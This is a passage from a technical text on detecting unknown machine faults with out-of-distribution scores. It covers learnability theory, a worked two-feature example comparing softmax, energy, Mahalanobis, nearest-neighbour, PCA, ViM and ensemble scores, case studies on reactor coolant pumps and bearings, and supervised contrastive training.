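Some faults on the list may be impossible to recognise as unknown. Suppose a classifier has been trained on the lamp in its normal state and with the switch stuck open, and then the lamp breaks. Both faults leave the lamp dark at either switch setting, so they produce the same observations and no classifier can recognise the broken lamp as new. Jung and Krysander call a fault detectable if it can produce at least one observation that the normal state cannot. To recognise a fault as unknown, the system needs an observation that no known state can produce.

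*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem for noisy data and many possible "worlds". Each world has one distribution of known data, which supplies the training samples, and one of unknown data, which is not used in training. Detection is learnable for a family of worlds if a single method approaches the lowest achievable error in every world as the amount of training data grows.

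A toy case shows how this can fail. A pump has one vibration measurement, and its known health states produce readings spread evenly between 0 and 10. In world A, the unknown fault produces readings between 20 and 30. In world B, it produces readings spread evenly between 8 and 10. In both worlds, half of the test samples come from the unknown fault. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learning method has no basis for choosing a different rule for each.

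The best rule for world A accepts everything from 0 to 10 and makes no errors. In world B, the same rule misses every unknown sample, for an error of 50%. The best rule for world B rejects all readings above 8. It catches the whole fault but also flags a fifth of the known samples, for an error of 10%. In world A, it would raise those false alarms unnecessarily. Even with unlimited training data, the best compromise is to reject readings between 8 and 10 with a probability of 80%, which leaves the error 8 percentage points above the minimum in both worlds.

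Fang and colleagues call the missing property compatibility. It requires that, across all worlds with the same known data, one rule can come as close as desired to the lowest possible error on known samples and to the lowest possible error on unknown ones. They proved that if the inputs are bounded and the family contains only finitely many distributions of known data, detection is learnable exactly when compatibility holds.

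Even if World B were the only possibility, the better way to handle readings between 8 and 10 would depend on how common the fault is. Accepting them causes fewer errors than rejecting them if the fault accounts for less than a sixth of the samples, and more errors if it accounts for over a sixth. The training data contain no examples of the fault, so they give no information about its share.

So no detector works for every possible unknown. *GradPCA* (2025) gives a short proof of a similar result. For any fixed detector, one can choose an unknown distribution that lies where the detector raises few alarms, so the detector does no better than guessing. A detector can still be useful in a particular plant. In world B, rejecting readings above 8 catches every unknown sample at a false alarm rate of 20%, which might be acceptable for a dangerous fault.

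### What a gap or a smooth distribution makes possible

One might hope that detection becomes learnable once known and unknown readings never coincide, a condition known as disjoint supports. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this is not enough. They distinguish two kinds of learnability:

- Uniform learnability means that, for a chosen error and level of confidence, one fixed number of training samples is enough in every world of the family. An engineer could plan the data collection in advance.
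- Non-uniform learnability means that the method still reaches the chosen error in every world and stops by itself, but the number of samples depends on the world and has no common limit.

If we assume only that known and unknown readings have disjoint supports, detection is not learnable in either sense. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its samples, and an unknown fault could lie in those gaps. If the known readings include 1.0 and 1.1, a reading of 1.05 could belong to a known state or to a new fault. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that if unknowns make up a share α of the samples, no method keeps its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case with disjoint supports. For α = 10%, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every sample as known.

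Fang and colleagues found an exception when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition, but the exception helps little in practice because a window of 504 readings from a 12-bit sensor has about 10¹⁸²⁰ possible values, too many for any dataset to cover.

A minimum distance between known and unknown data is more useful. Suppose every unknown reading lies more than a distance τ from every possible known reading, and the engineer knows τ. The learning method can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training sample, accept everything inside the balls and reject the rest. No unknown reading can fall inside a ball, so the method never accepts one. False alarms become rarer as more training samples fill the remaining gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that this makes detection non-uniformly learnable, and uniformly learnable if the known data also lie within a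 region of known maximum size.

The maximum size matters because it limits the number of possible gaps. If known readings run from 0 to 10 and τ = 0.5, the range can be divided into 20 intervals of width 0.5, and a training sample anywhere in an interval covers all of it. After n independent samples, the expected share of known readings in intervals without a sample is at most 20/(2.718n), so 740 samples keep the expected false alarm rate below 1%. Ten features with 20 intervals each give about 10¹³ cells, and the same calculation then requires hundreds of trillions of samples. The guarantee is therefore practical only for a few features, or for data that occupy a small part of the feature space. Overlapping windows from one recording also count for much less than independent samples.

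Detection can be possible without a fixed gap if one of the two distributions has a smooth density. The precise condition is Hölder continuity, which limits how quickly the density f can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ,

where the engineer knows the constants C and γ. If the density of the unknown fault is zero at a known reading, it must still be low nearby. With C = γ = 1 and a single measurement, a ball of radius 0.1 around a known sample contains at most 1% of the unknown fault's readings. The learning method can therefore use small balls, with a radius that keeps the total risk low. If the known density is the smooth one, the method instead estimates that density and accepts only regions where it is high enough. In both cases, the supports must still be disjoint, and uniform learnability again requires a limit on the size of the known region.

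Garov and Chaudhuri also considered convex known regions, in which every point between two known points is also known. This assumption is risky for fault data because a combined fault may lie between the two single faults in feature space, and a detector that accepts every point between them would miss it.

### From theorems to sensors and faults

Engineers can turn each of these conditions into a question about a real machine. For overlap, they can ask whether an unknown fault could produce the same readings as a known state. The answer depends partly on how the machine is running. A broken lamp, for example, looks normal until the switch is closed. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) defines a fault's detectability separately for each control input, as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the test results expected with the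 fault and those expected without it. A brief test manoeuvre may therefore reveal a fault that doesn't show during steady running.

Whether a fault can be detected also depends on how long the system is observed. A sensor frozen at a plausible value looks normal in any single reading, but a minute of identical readings reveals the fault. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching*, Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues (2026) therefore compare whole trajectories. They call a fault ε-detectable if the distribution of trajectories with the fault is at least a distance ε from the normal one. Their preferred distance, the 2-Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. They apply the method to a spacecraft's attitude control, where actuators and sensors can fail at the same time.

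For the gap τ, engineers need to compare how far the smallest fault worth catching moves the features with the ordinary noise. Lundgren and Jung estimate this from recordings using the KL divergence between a fault's data and the data of other health states. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). Suppose a 5% sensor error shifts a residual by one standard deviation and a 20% error shifts it by four. The divergences are 0.5 and 8, so the smaller error is far harder to recognise from one reading. Over 20 independent readings, its divergence adds up to 10. A longer window can make a small fault detectable, but it delays the alarm.

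Smoothness means that readings change gradually as a fault grows and conditions vary. This is plausible for temperatures and vibration levels, but not for on-off signals or a dead sensor that always reports exactly zero. The machine's permitted loads, speeds and temperatures limit the known region, provided that operators keep to them. The training recordings should span that whole range, since any part without recordings can cause false alarms.

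### A check with a held-out fault

If engineers have recordings of a fault, they can test directly whether it is detectable. They train the fault classifier without that fault, then use it to compute feature vectors for all the recordings. Next, they train a second classifier on only those feature vectors, with labels, to separate the withheld fault from the known states, and test it on recordings it has not seen. As in the oracle experiment on images, the result indicates how well any score based on those features could detect the fault.

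The limit can be calculated. Suppose the best possible classifier is right in a share A of cases, with equal numbers of known and withheld samples. With T = 2A − 1, no score on the same features can have an AUROC above

½ + T − T²/2.

If A is 60%, T is 0.2 and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.68, whatever score is used. A trained classifier may perform worse than the best possible one, so before concluding that the features are inadequate, engineers should try both a linear and a flexible model, with enough recordings of the fault. A good result is necessary for detection but does not guarantee it, because the real detector must find the fault without having been trained on it.

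If the check fails, engineers should repeat it on the raw measurements, which may contain information that the features have lost. If the second classifier succeeds on the raw measurements, the sensors register the fault, and engineers should retrain the network or add features. If it fails there too, a better score won't help, and the machine needs another sensor, a longer observation window or a test manoeuvre that makes the fault visible.

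## Choosing a score for how unfamiliar an observation is

A check with a held-out fault shows whether a network's features contain enough information to recognise that fault as new. The detector must then reduce the features to a single score without any examples of the fault. Most of the dozens of proposed scores belong to a few families. Some use only the classifier's outputs, some measure distances between feature vectors, some measure how well an input can be rebuilt from familiar patterns, and some compare the outputs of several networks.

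### Two health states and four test points

One small example can show how each family works and where it fails. Suppose a network produces two features, x₁ and x₂, and has learned two equally common health states. The feature vectors of state A centre on (0, 0) and those of state B on (4, 0). Within each state, both features follow independent bell curves with a variance of 1. The logits

z_A = 4 − 2x₁ and z_B = 2x₁ − 4

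then give the correct probability of each state. They omit x₂ because it has the same distribution in both states.

Four points serve as tests:

- (4, 0) is the centre of state B and entirely ordinary.
- (2, 0) lies midway between the states, 2 standard deviations from each centre. About one known sample in seven lies at least that far from its own centre.
- (9, 0) lies 5 standard deviations beyond the centre of B, on the side away from A. Only about 4 known samples in a million lie that far out.
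- (4, 6) lies 6 standard deviations from the centre of B, along the second feature.

A useful score should be highest at (9, 0) and (4, 6).

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The softmax score uses the maximum softmax probability:

s = 1 − max p_c

At (2, 0) both logits are 0, so each state has probability ½ and the score is 0.5. At (9, 0) the logits are −14 and 14, and the score is 7 × 10⁻¹³. The ranking is backwards, for the same reason that Chow's rule accepts inputs far from every known class.

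Two other scores skip softmax and use the raw logits. The maximum-logit score is s = −max z_c, and the energy score is

s = −log Σ exp(z_c).

The log-sum-exp in the energy score is a smoothed maximum, so the energy and maximum-logit scores nearly agree when one logit is well above the rest. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) puts a minus sign in front of the log-sum-exp, so that higher values mean less familiar inputs, while *MM++* (2026) leaves it out.

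Energy can distinguish pairs of logits that have the same softmax probabilities. For example, the logits in (4, −4) and (−6, −14) both differ by 8, so softmax gives the leading state a probability of 0.9997 for both pairs, but their energy scores are −4.0 and 6.0. The second pair reflects weak evidence for both states, and its higher energy correctly marks it as less familiar.

The energy score helps only if unfamiliar inputs lower the logits, and in the example they do not. The point (9, 0) has an energy score of −14, so it appears more familiar than the centre of state B, which scores −4. The point (4, 6) also scores −4, because the logits ignore the second feature.

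Setting the logits to z_c = −d_c²/2, where d_c is the distance from the point to the centre of state c, corrects the ranking. The difference between the two logits is unchanged at every point, so the probabilities are unchanged too. But the energy score is now 0 at (4, 0), 1.3 at (2, 0), 12.5 at (9, 0) and 18 at (4, 6), which is the right order. Two classifiers with identical probabilities and training loss can therefore rank the same inputs in opposite ways, and ordinary training does not favour the useful one.

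Energy has had mixed results in practice, which fits this. On brain-wave recordings of epileptic seizures, *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.642 for energy on unknown classes and 0.551 for softmax. The classifier was only 55% to 74% accurate on the known seizure types, which limits any score built on it. But in the photograph tests of Li, Lu and colleagues, scores based on raw logits still missed most unknown images.

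### Distance to the training data

Distance scores compare the feature vector h of a new input with stored information about the training data. The Mahalanobis distance to state c is

d_c = √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)],

where μ_c is the average feature vector of that state and Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary and correlate within states. The score is the smallest d_c. In the example, Σ is the identity matrix, so the score is the ordinary distance: 0, 2, 5 and 6 at the four points. If the second feature had a standard deviation of 3, the score at (4, 6) would fall from 6 to 2.

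The score works less well in real networks, which have many more features. A ResNet-18, for example, has a feature vector of length 512. If these features are independent with unit variance, a typical known sample lies √512 ≈ 22.6 from its centre. A fault that shifts one feature by 5 standard deviations raises the typical distance only to √537 ≈ 23.2. The AUROC is then about 0.7, compared with 0.999 for the same shift with two features.

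Engineers also have to estimate Σ, which has 131,328 separate entries for 512 features. With 450 training samples from three states, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula fails without a correction. *CORE* (2026) lists this kind of problem as a typical failure of the Mahalanobis distance. The distance also assumes that each state forms a roughly elliptical cloud, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes. If engineers record a fault at only two loads, its features may form two clouds. A single ellipse around both also covers the empty space between them, where a new fault could go unnoticed.

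Two common modifications each remove some information. The relative Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest state minus the squared distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the training data. The subtraction cancels features that vary in the same way in every state. In the example, the score is 4 at (2, 0) and 15.2 at (9, 0), but −0.8 at both (4, 0) and (4, 6). The last two points score the same because the second feature, the only one that shows (4, 6) is unusual, has cancelled completely.

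*Mahalanobis++* (2025) proposes the other modification, which scales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances. The points (4, 0) and (9, 0) then both become (1, 0), so the score can't distinguish a known fault from an unknown one that excites the same features, only more strongly. The scaling often helps on photographs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores and found that the scaled version was the best in 34% of its ImageNet tests, compared with 6% for the unscaled one.

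The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It is the distance from h to the k-th closest feature vector in the training data:

s = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

With 500 training samples per state and k = 1, typical scores in the example are 0.05 at (4, 0), 0.1 at (2, 0), 2.2 at (9, 0) and 3.1 at (4, 6). One stray or mislabelled recording can make a new fault look familiar when k = 1, so researchers often use a larger k. But a larger k can make even ordinary examples of a rare state look unfamiliar. If k = 50 and a known fault has only 30 training samples, the fiftieth-nearest neighbour of any example of that fault belongs to another state.

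*CORE* describes another problem, hubness. In spaces with many dimensions, a few training points become the nearest neighbours of very many inputs, including unfamiliar ones, which then appear too close to the known data. To compute the score, the system must also keep the training data in memory, which takes about 200 megabytes for 100,000 windows with 512 features each.

*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* applies two distance rules to bearing faults. The first rejects a sample as unknown if it is more than 3 standard deviations from the nearest class. In the example, this rule accepts (2, 0) and rejects (9, 0). The second rejects a sample if its distance to the nearest class divided by its distance to the second-nearest class exceeds 0.3. This ratio is 1 at (2, 0) and 0.56 at (9, 0), so the second rule rejects both.

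The ratio rule mainly detects ambiguity and needs widely separated classes. With centres 4 standard deviations apart, as in the example, it would also flag about 45% of known samples. A team that borrows the 0.3 threshold should first check how far apart its classes are.

### Reconstruction error and virtual-logit matching

Known data often vary strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions with the most variance. The detector keeps the strongest of them, as the columns of a matrix P, and rebuilds each feature vector from those alone:

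ĥ = μ + PPᵀ(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all training features. The score is the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖, the size of the part of the feature vector that the kept directions cannot reproduce.

In the example, the variance is 5 along x₁ (1 within the states plus 4 between them) and 1 along x₂. If the detector keeps one direction, it keeps x₁, and the error is |x₂|. The score is 6 at (4, 6) but 0 at (9, 0), because (9, 0) is extreme only along x₁, which the detector can rebuild. Autoencoders, neural networks trained to compress and rebuild their inputs, can fail in the same way if they also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well.

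Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, combines this error with the logits. It turns the error into the logit of an extra, imaginary class:

z₀ = α‖h − ĥ‖

The constant α makes the average virtual logit on the training data equal to the average largest real logit. ViM then applies softmax to all the logits together, and the score is the probability of the imaginary class:

s = exp(z₀) / [exp(z₀) + Σ exp(z_c)]

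In the example, α is about 5.06. At (4, 6) the virtual logit is 30.3, far above the real logits of 4 and −4, so the score is almost 1. At (9, 0) the virtual logit is 0 and one real logit is 14, so the score is 8 × 10⁻⁷. ViM corrects the softmax score where the error is large, but it still misses inputs that are extreme only in the kept directions.

### Reconstruction of each fault in a reactor coolant pump

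A separate reconstruction model for each health state can describe the known data more tightly. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, applied this idea to the pumps that drive cooling water through a nuclear reactor. Their data record the displacement of a shaft in two perpendicular directions, 8,500 times a second. They converted each recording into three small images: an orbit plot, which traces the shaft's path, and two recurrence plots, one for each direction, which mark pairs of moments when the shaft was in nearly the same position.

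A ResNet-18 turns the images into features z, and each known state c has its own autoencoder A_c. The reconstruction error is the sum of the absolute differences:

d_c = ‖z − A_c(z)‖₁

The state with the smallest error becomes the provisional diagnosis. The system then combines that error with the maximum softmax probability from a separate output layer, weighting both equally, and rejects the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

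The method also defines class probabilities, proportional to exp(−γd_c), but these alone would not detect unknown faults. Suppose each autoencoder in the two-state example can produce only the centre of its own state. The errors for A and B are 4 and 0 at (4, 0), 9 and 5 at (9, 0), and 10 and 6 at (4, 6). The difference is always 4, so with γ = 1 state B has a probability of 0.98 at all three points. The smallest error does distinguish the points, since it is 0 at the first, 5 at the second and 6 at the third.

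Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated vibration and on recordings from a laboratory rig. The simulated training set had 800 samples from four states: normal, unbalance, heavy shaft preload and mild shaft preload. The unknown faults in the simulated test were a combined misalignment and two mixtures of unbalance with oil whirl, an instability of the oil film in the bearing. For the rig test, they trained on 450 samples of normal operation, unbalance and misalignment, and used rubbing between shaft and housing as the unknown fault. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, in per cent. OpenMax adjusts the logits using extreme value theory.

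| Data and input | Class-specific reconstruction | OpenMax | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, orbit plot only | 85.6 | 67.8 | 76.6 |
| Simulated, all three images | 99.7 | 91.6 | 76.1 |
| Rig, orbit plot only | 97.1 | 92.2 | 86.4 |
| Rig, all three images | 99.0 | 97.0 | 79.9 |

Reconstruction was the most accurate method in every row, but the choice of input mattered at least as much. On the simulated data, adding the recurrence plots raised reconstruction's accuracy by 14 percentage points, whereas reconstruction beat softmax by 9 points when both used orbit plots alone. The comparison also mixes two effects, because the proposed method changes both how the network is trained and the score.

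Overall accuracy doesn't show how many unknown faults each method accepted. On the rig's validation data, the softmax threshold scored exactly 75.0% in all five runs, with either input. If the three known states and the unknown fault had equal numbers of samples, a method would get this score by naming every known sample correctly and accepting every unknown one. Under the same assumption, the proposed method's 99.0% test accuracy would mean a false acceptance rate of at most 4%.

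The test was somewhat easier than detecting a truly unforeseen fault, because Kim and colleagues chose thresholds and other settings on validation data that contained unknown faults. In the simulation, these faults included oil whirl, which was also part of two test faults. The study contains no recordings from a working reactor, and they name such recordings as the next step.

A broader comparison also favours fitting a separate reconstruction to each class. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested eight published scores, along with variants of their own, on 13 collections of multivariate time series, from epilepsy recordings to road traffic. They trained on half of the classes in each collection and used the other half as unknowns. Most scores were unreliable, including energy and the softmax probability. Scores that modelled the features of each class separately did best,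 notably one based on PCA reconstruction. Many of the training sets had fewer than 300 samples, so they resemble fault data more than they resemble the large image collections on which researchers developed most of these scores.

### Disagreement between networks

Networks trained on the same known states from different starting points should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on others. A deep ensemble trains several such networks separately. A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution and draws a new set of weights for every pass, so one network can produce many different answers to the same input.

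Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications*, tested the Bayesian version on bearings. For each window they drew 100 sets of weights and computed four scores. One is the entropy of the average probabilities p̄_c:

H = −Σ p̄_c log p̄_c

Another is the largest range of any class probability over the 100 passes:

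R = max_c [max_m p_c⁽ᵐ⁾ − min_m p_c⁽ᵐ⁾]

The remaining two use standard deviations instead of ranges. Entropy measures more than disagreement between passes. H is 0.69 both when every pass gives two states 50% each and when half of the passes are certain of one state and half of the other, but R is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The network learned to recognize healthy bearings and bearings with an inner-race defect, an outer-race defect, or combined defects in both races and a ball. The unknown fault was a defect in a ball alone. All four scores separated random noise from the known states with an AUROC of at least 0.994. On the ball defect, entropy had an AUROC of 0.895 and the range 0.865. Zhou and colleagues also distorted the signals of known states to imitate sensor faults. On these signals, the range did better than entropy. For a simulated fault that magnified every reading,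 the range scored 0.907 and entropy 0.823.

The figures for the ball defect need some caution because the combined-defect class in the training data already included a damaged ball, so the fault was not entirely new. Zhou and colleagues showed single examples on which an ordinary network was confidently wrong, but they gave no AUROC for that network, so the study can't be used to tell how much the 100 passes improved on a plain softmax score.

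Disagreement can also miss unfamiliar observations, as the two-state example shows. Suppose three networks place the boundary between the states at x₁ = 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. At (2, 0) they give state B probabilities of 0.69, 0.50 and 0.31, a range of 0.38. At (9, 0) all three give B a probability of almost 1, and the range is about 10⁻¹². They can disagree at (4, 6) only if their outputs depend differently on the second feature. If they add −1.5x₂, 0 and 1.5x₂ to the difference between the logits, the probabilities of B there are 0.45, 0.9997 and almost 1.

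An ensemble therefore works best when its members differ where the training data don't constrain them. *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis approach with uncertainty-aware deep ensembles* (Han and Li, 2022) uses deep ensembles to warn of unseen machine faults and reports clear advantages in two case studies. For gearboxes, *Trustworthy Diagnostics With Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the ensemble members different activation functions, then keeps a selection of members that are consistent with one another on known data but not too similar.

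The next table lists the scores at the four test points.

| Score | (4, 0) ordinary | (2, 0) between states | (9, 0) far beyond B | (4, 6) far along x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0003 | 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0003 |
| Maximum logit | −4 | 0 | −14 | −4 |
| Energy | −4.0 | −0.7 | −14.0 | −4.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.8 | 4 | 15.2 | −0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
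| PCA reconstruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| ViM | 0.02 | 0.33 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | almost 1 |
| Range over three networks | 0.0006 | 0.38 | 10⁻¹² | 0.55 |

The distance scores do so well partly because the example has only two features and perfectly bell-shaped classes.

### Whether any score wins everywhere

No single score works best for every network. The most controlled evidence comes from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which compared 21 scores on eight sets of unknown images. The paper used 56 versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which differed mainly in how they were trained. SCALE, which adjusts the features before computing energy, had the best average rank, but that rank was 5.15, so even SCALE was usually not the best choice for a particular network.

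Krumpl and colleagues then found that the type of unknown image accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The combination of score and training method accounted for 21%, far more than either did alone. Some scores work best on plainly trained networks, on which their designers probably developed them, and lose much of their advantage when training includes strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images. For strongly regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics.

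The best score also depends on how far the unknown is from the known data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that, for convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit did best on unknowns close to the known classes, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on distant ones. For vision transformers, a newer design, reconstruction scores and ViM often did best. A new fault can be close or distant. In the simulated chemical plant, the sticking valve was probably close to the known classes and the lost feed distant from them.

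Even this pattern has exceptions. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 scores on unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set. A Mahalanobis-type score was the best, or within 2.3 percentage points of the best, for every network. But at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known images, the best combination of network and score accepted 64.4% of the unknown ones. One network accepted an average of 21% of unknown images on other test sets but 65% on this one.

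The best method can also change with the unknown class within a single sensor dataset, so testing on only one unknown class can mislead. *Hi-OSCAR*, a 2025 study of human activity recognition with wearable sensors, withheld one activity at a time to serve as the unknown. Its proposed method ranked first when the unknown activity was dragging an object and second when it was riding a tram. When the activity was running, the method's AUROC was only 0.295, well below chance.

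In some applications every score fails. *MOOD* (2026) covers 264 settings in which networks predict the properties of materials, and every unsupervised score had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5). Even supervised detectors averaged only 0.554, so the features probably contained too little information about the unknowns.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come closest to a general solution. They derive a function that reshapes each feature before scoring, and report that it was the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three on every dataset and network they tested. Their tests used images, however, and a method that ranks highly could still perform poorly on pump data if all the methods do.

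### What each score needs

The first choice is what the score should detect. Krumpl and colleagues found that the softmax score separated unknown images from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified known ones with only 0.677. For the nearest-neighbour score, the values were 0.891 and 0.840. A high softmax score therefore often means the classifier is confusing two known states. This can help prevent a wrong repair, but it should not start a search for a new fault. A system can report the two cases separately, as Boatas and colleagues did.

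Many scores have settings that someone must choose, such as the number of neighbours, the number of directions to keep or the point at which to clip large features. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) notes that researchers often choose such settings using a sample of unknowns, which a plant may not have. If engineers use a held-out fault for this, they need a different one for the final test.

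Combining several scores with fitted weights increases the risk. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines a series of such combinations and finds that reported performance improves along the series, but performance on unknown datasets left out of the fitting does not. A simpler method, which needs no fitted weights, is to raise an alarm when either of two scores passes its own threshold. If each threshold gives a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the combined rate is at most 5%. The two scores should have different weaknesses. For example, reconstruction error and energy both miss the point (9, 0), so either would be better combined with a distance score.

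Computing time seldom determines which score to choose, except for ensembles. Comparing one window with 100,000 stored feature vectors takes about 51 million multiplications, far fewer than the roughly 1.8 billion a ResNet-18 needs to process one standard-size image. A Bayesian network with 100 passes repeats the whole classification 100 times, which may be too slow for a vehicle's onboard controller but acceptable for a daily pump check.

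| Score | Labels and settings | Stored data | Extra computing per window | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None beyond the classifier's own labels | None | Almost none | As a baseline, and to catch confusion between known states |
| Maximum logit or energy | As for softmax | None | Almost none | When only the classifier's outputs are available and a held-out fault confirms a gain over softmax |
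| Mahalanobis | Labels for the class averages | One average per state and one covariance matrix | A few matrix operations | When each state forms one compact cloud and has many samples |
| Nearest neighbour | No labels; a choice of k | All training feature vectors, or a sample of them | Grows with the number stored | When states have irregular shapes and no known state is very rare |
| PCA reconstruction | Labels only if fitted to each state; a choice of how many directions to keep | An average and the kept directions | Two small matrix operations | When a new fault is likely to break the usual relations between features |
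| ViM | Classifier's labels; a choice of how many directions to keep | As for PCA, plus α | As for PCA | When both the logits and the reconstruction error carry useful information |
| Autoencoder for each state | Labels and new training | One small network per state | One pass through each autoencoder | When the team can retrain the system and the list of states is short |
| Ensemble or Bayesian network | Labels and new training | Several networks, or about twice the usual number of weights | One full pass per member or sample | When decisions can wait and tests confirm that the networks disagree on held-out faults |

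## Training the classifier so that unknown faults stand apart

A score can use only what the network's feature vectors contain, and training determines what they contain. Training can pack the samples of each known state closer together, which leaves more empty space where a new fault would stand out. It can also make the network keep features it doesn't need to tell the known states apart.

### Tighter classes and richer features

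In the two-state example used to compare scores, about 14% of known samples lie at least as far from their own centre as the midpoint between the states. If training halves the spread without moving the centres, that share falls to about 0.03%, and a fault at the midpoint becomes easy to detect. But training might also discard the second feature, because it does not help to separate A from B. The point (4, 6) would then fall on the centre of state B, and no score could distinguish it from that state.

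Ordinary training already pulls the feature vectors of each class towards their average, an effect known as neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of an image-recognition network. Layers with more collapse detected unknown images better (a correlation of 0.77), but their features were less useful for learning to classify new kinds of image (a correlation of −0.60). In a plant, being able to learn new classes matters after an alarm, when engineers want to add the new fault to the classifier.

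Harun and colleagues therefore give the two tasks different layers. A later block with fixed weights encourages tight classes for detection. In the earlier layers, an extra term in the loss keeps the feature vectors spread out:

L_spread = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(distance from zᵢ to its nearest neighbour in the batch)

The term grows without limit as the distance between two feature vectors approaches zero. A nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.1 contributes 2.3 to the sum, and one at 0.01 contributes 4.6.

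Other evidence suggests that diverse features help detection itself. *Informed Mixing* (2025) reports that supervised training suppresses differences within a class, and that networks also trained on a self-supervised task, which needs no labels, had more diverse features and recognised unknown classes better. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) also links diverse features to better detection. These results are compatible with the benefit of tight classes, because tightening helps only if the network keeps a feature that the new fault changes.

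### The supervised contrastive loss

Cross-entropy trains a network to put each sample on the right side of a boundary, while contrastive training works directly on the distances between samples. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version that fault-diagnosis researchers now use.

The program takes a batch of labelled windows and makes two randomly altered copies of each. The network turns every copy into a vector z of length 1, so the product zᵢ·zₐ measures the similarity of two copies, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. One copy, i, serves as the anchor. Copies with the same label are its positives, and all others are its negatives. A softmax over the similarities gives each other copy a share:

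Pᵢₐ = exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) / Σ_b exp(zᵢ·z_b/τ)

The sum covers every copy except the anchor, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the closest copies dominate. If the anchor has n positives, its loss is the average negative logarithm of their shares:

Lᵢ = −(1/n) Σ log Pᵢₚ

The total loss is the sum of Lᵢ over all copies, with each copy used once as the anchor. Differentiating Lᵢ shows how training moves the anchor. Apart from a common factor of 1/τ, each positive pulls the anchor closer with a strength of 1/n − Pᵢₚ, and each negative pushes it away with a strength equal to that negative's share.

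Suppose the anchor is an inner-race window, and the batch contains two more inner-race windows, one outer-race window and one healthy window. With τ = 0.5, the values are:

| Other window | Similarity to anchor | Share | Effect on anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner race, close | 0.9 | 0.47 | Pull of 0.03 |
| Inner race, distant | 0.5 | 0.21 | Pull of 0.29 |
| Outer race | 0.6 | 0.26 | Push of 0.26 |
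| Healthy | −0.2 | 0.05 | Push of 0.05 |

The loss is 1.15. Training mainly pulls the distant inner-race window closer and pushes away the outer-race window that lies too close. If it raises both inner-race similarities to 0.95 and lowers the outer-race one to −0.2, the loss falls to 0.79. It can't fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the two positives have to share the probability.

That sharing has a side effect, which *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes as treating positives as negatives. With τ = 0.1, the close inner-race window has a share of 0.94. Because this exceeds ½, the loss pushes the window away from the anchor with a strength of 0.44, even though both have the same fault.

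A random batch may contain only one window of a rare fault, leaving that window's altered copy as its only positive. Engineers should therefore draw a similar number of windows from each state. The alterations must also preserve the features that identify the fault. Stretching a recording in time, for example, changes its impact rate, which distinguishes a pit in a bearing's inner race from one in the outer race.

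The loss has no term for unknown faults. *SphOR* (2025) warns that a network that relies on attributes shared by the known classes can place unknown classes close to the known ones. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether contrastive training helps.

### A test on four held-out bearing faults

Song and colleagues ran such an experiment on the Case Western Reserve bearings, at a single load of 2 horsepower. They first trained the network with the contrastive loss. Then they added a classification layer and trained the whole network again with cross-entropy. For each of the five known states they stored a prototype, the average feature vector p of its samples. A new window's score is the product

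z · p_ŝ,

where ŝ is the state that the classifier names. This is the simplified Hopfield energy, and a high value means a familiar window. They set the threshold so that 5% of known training windows fell below it.

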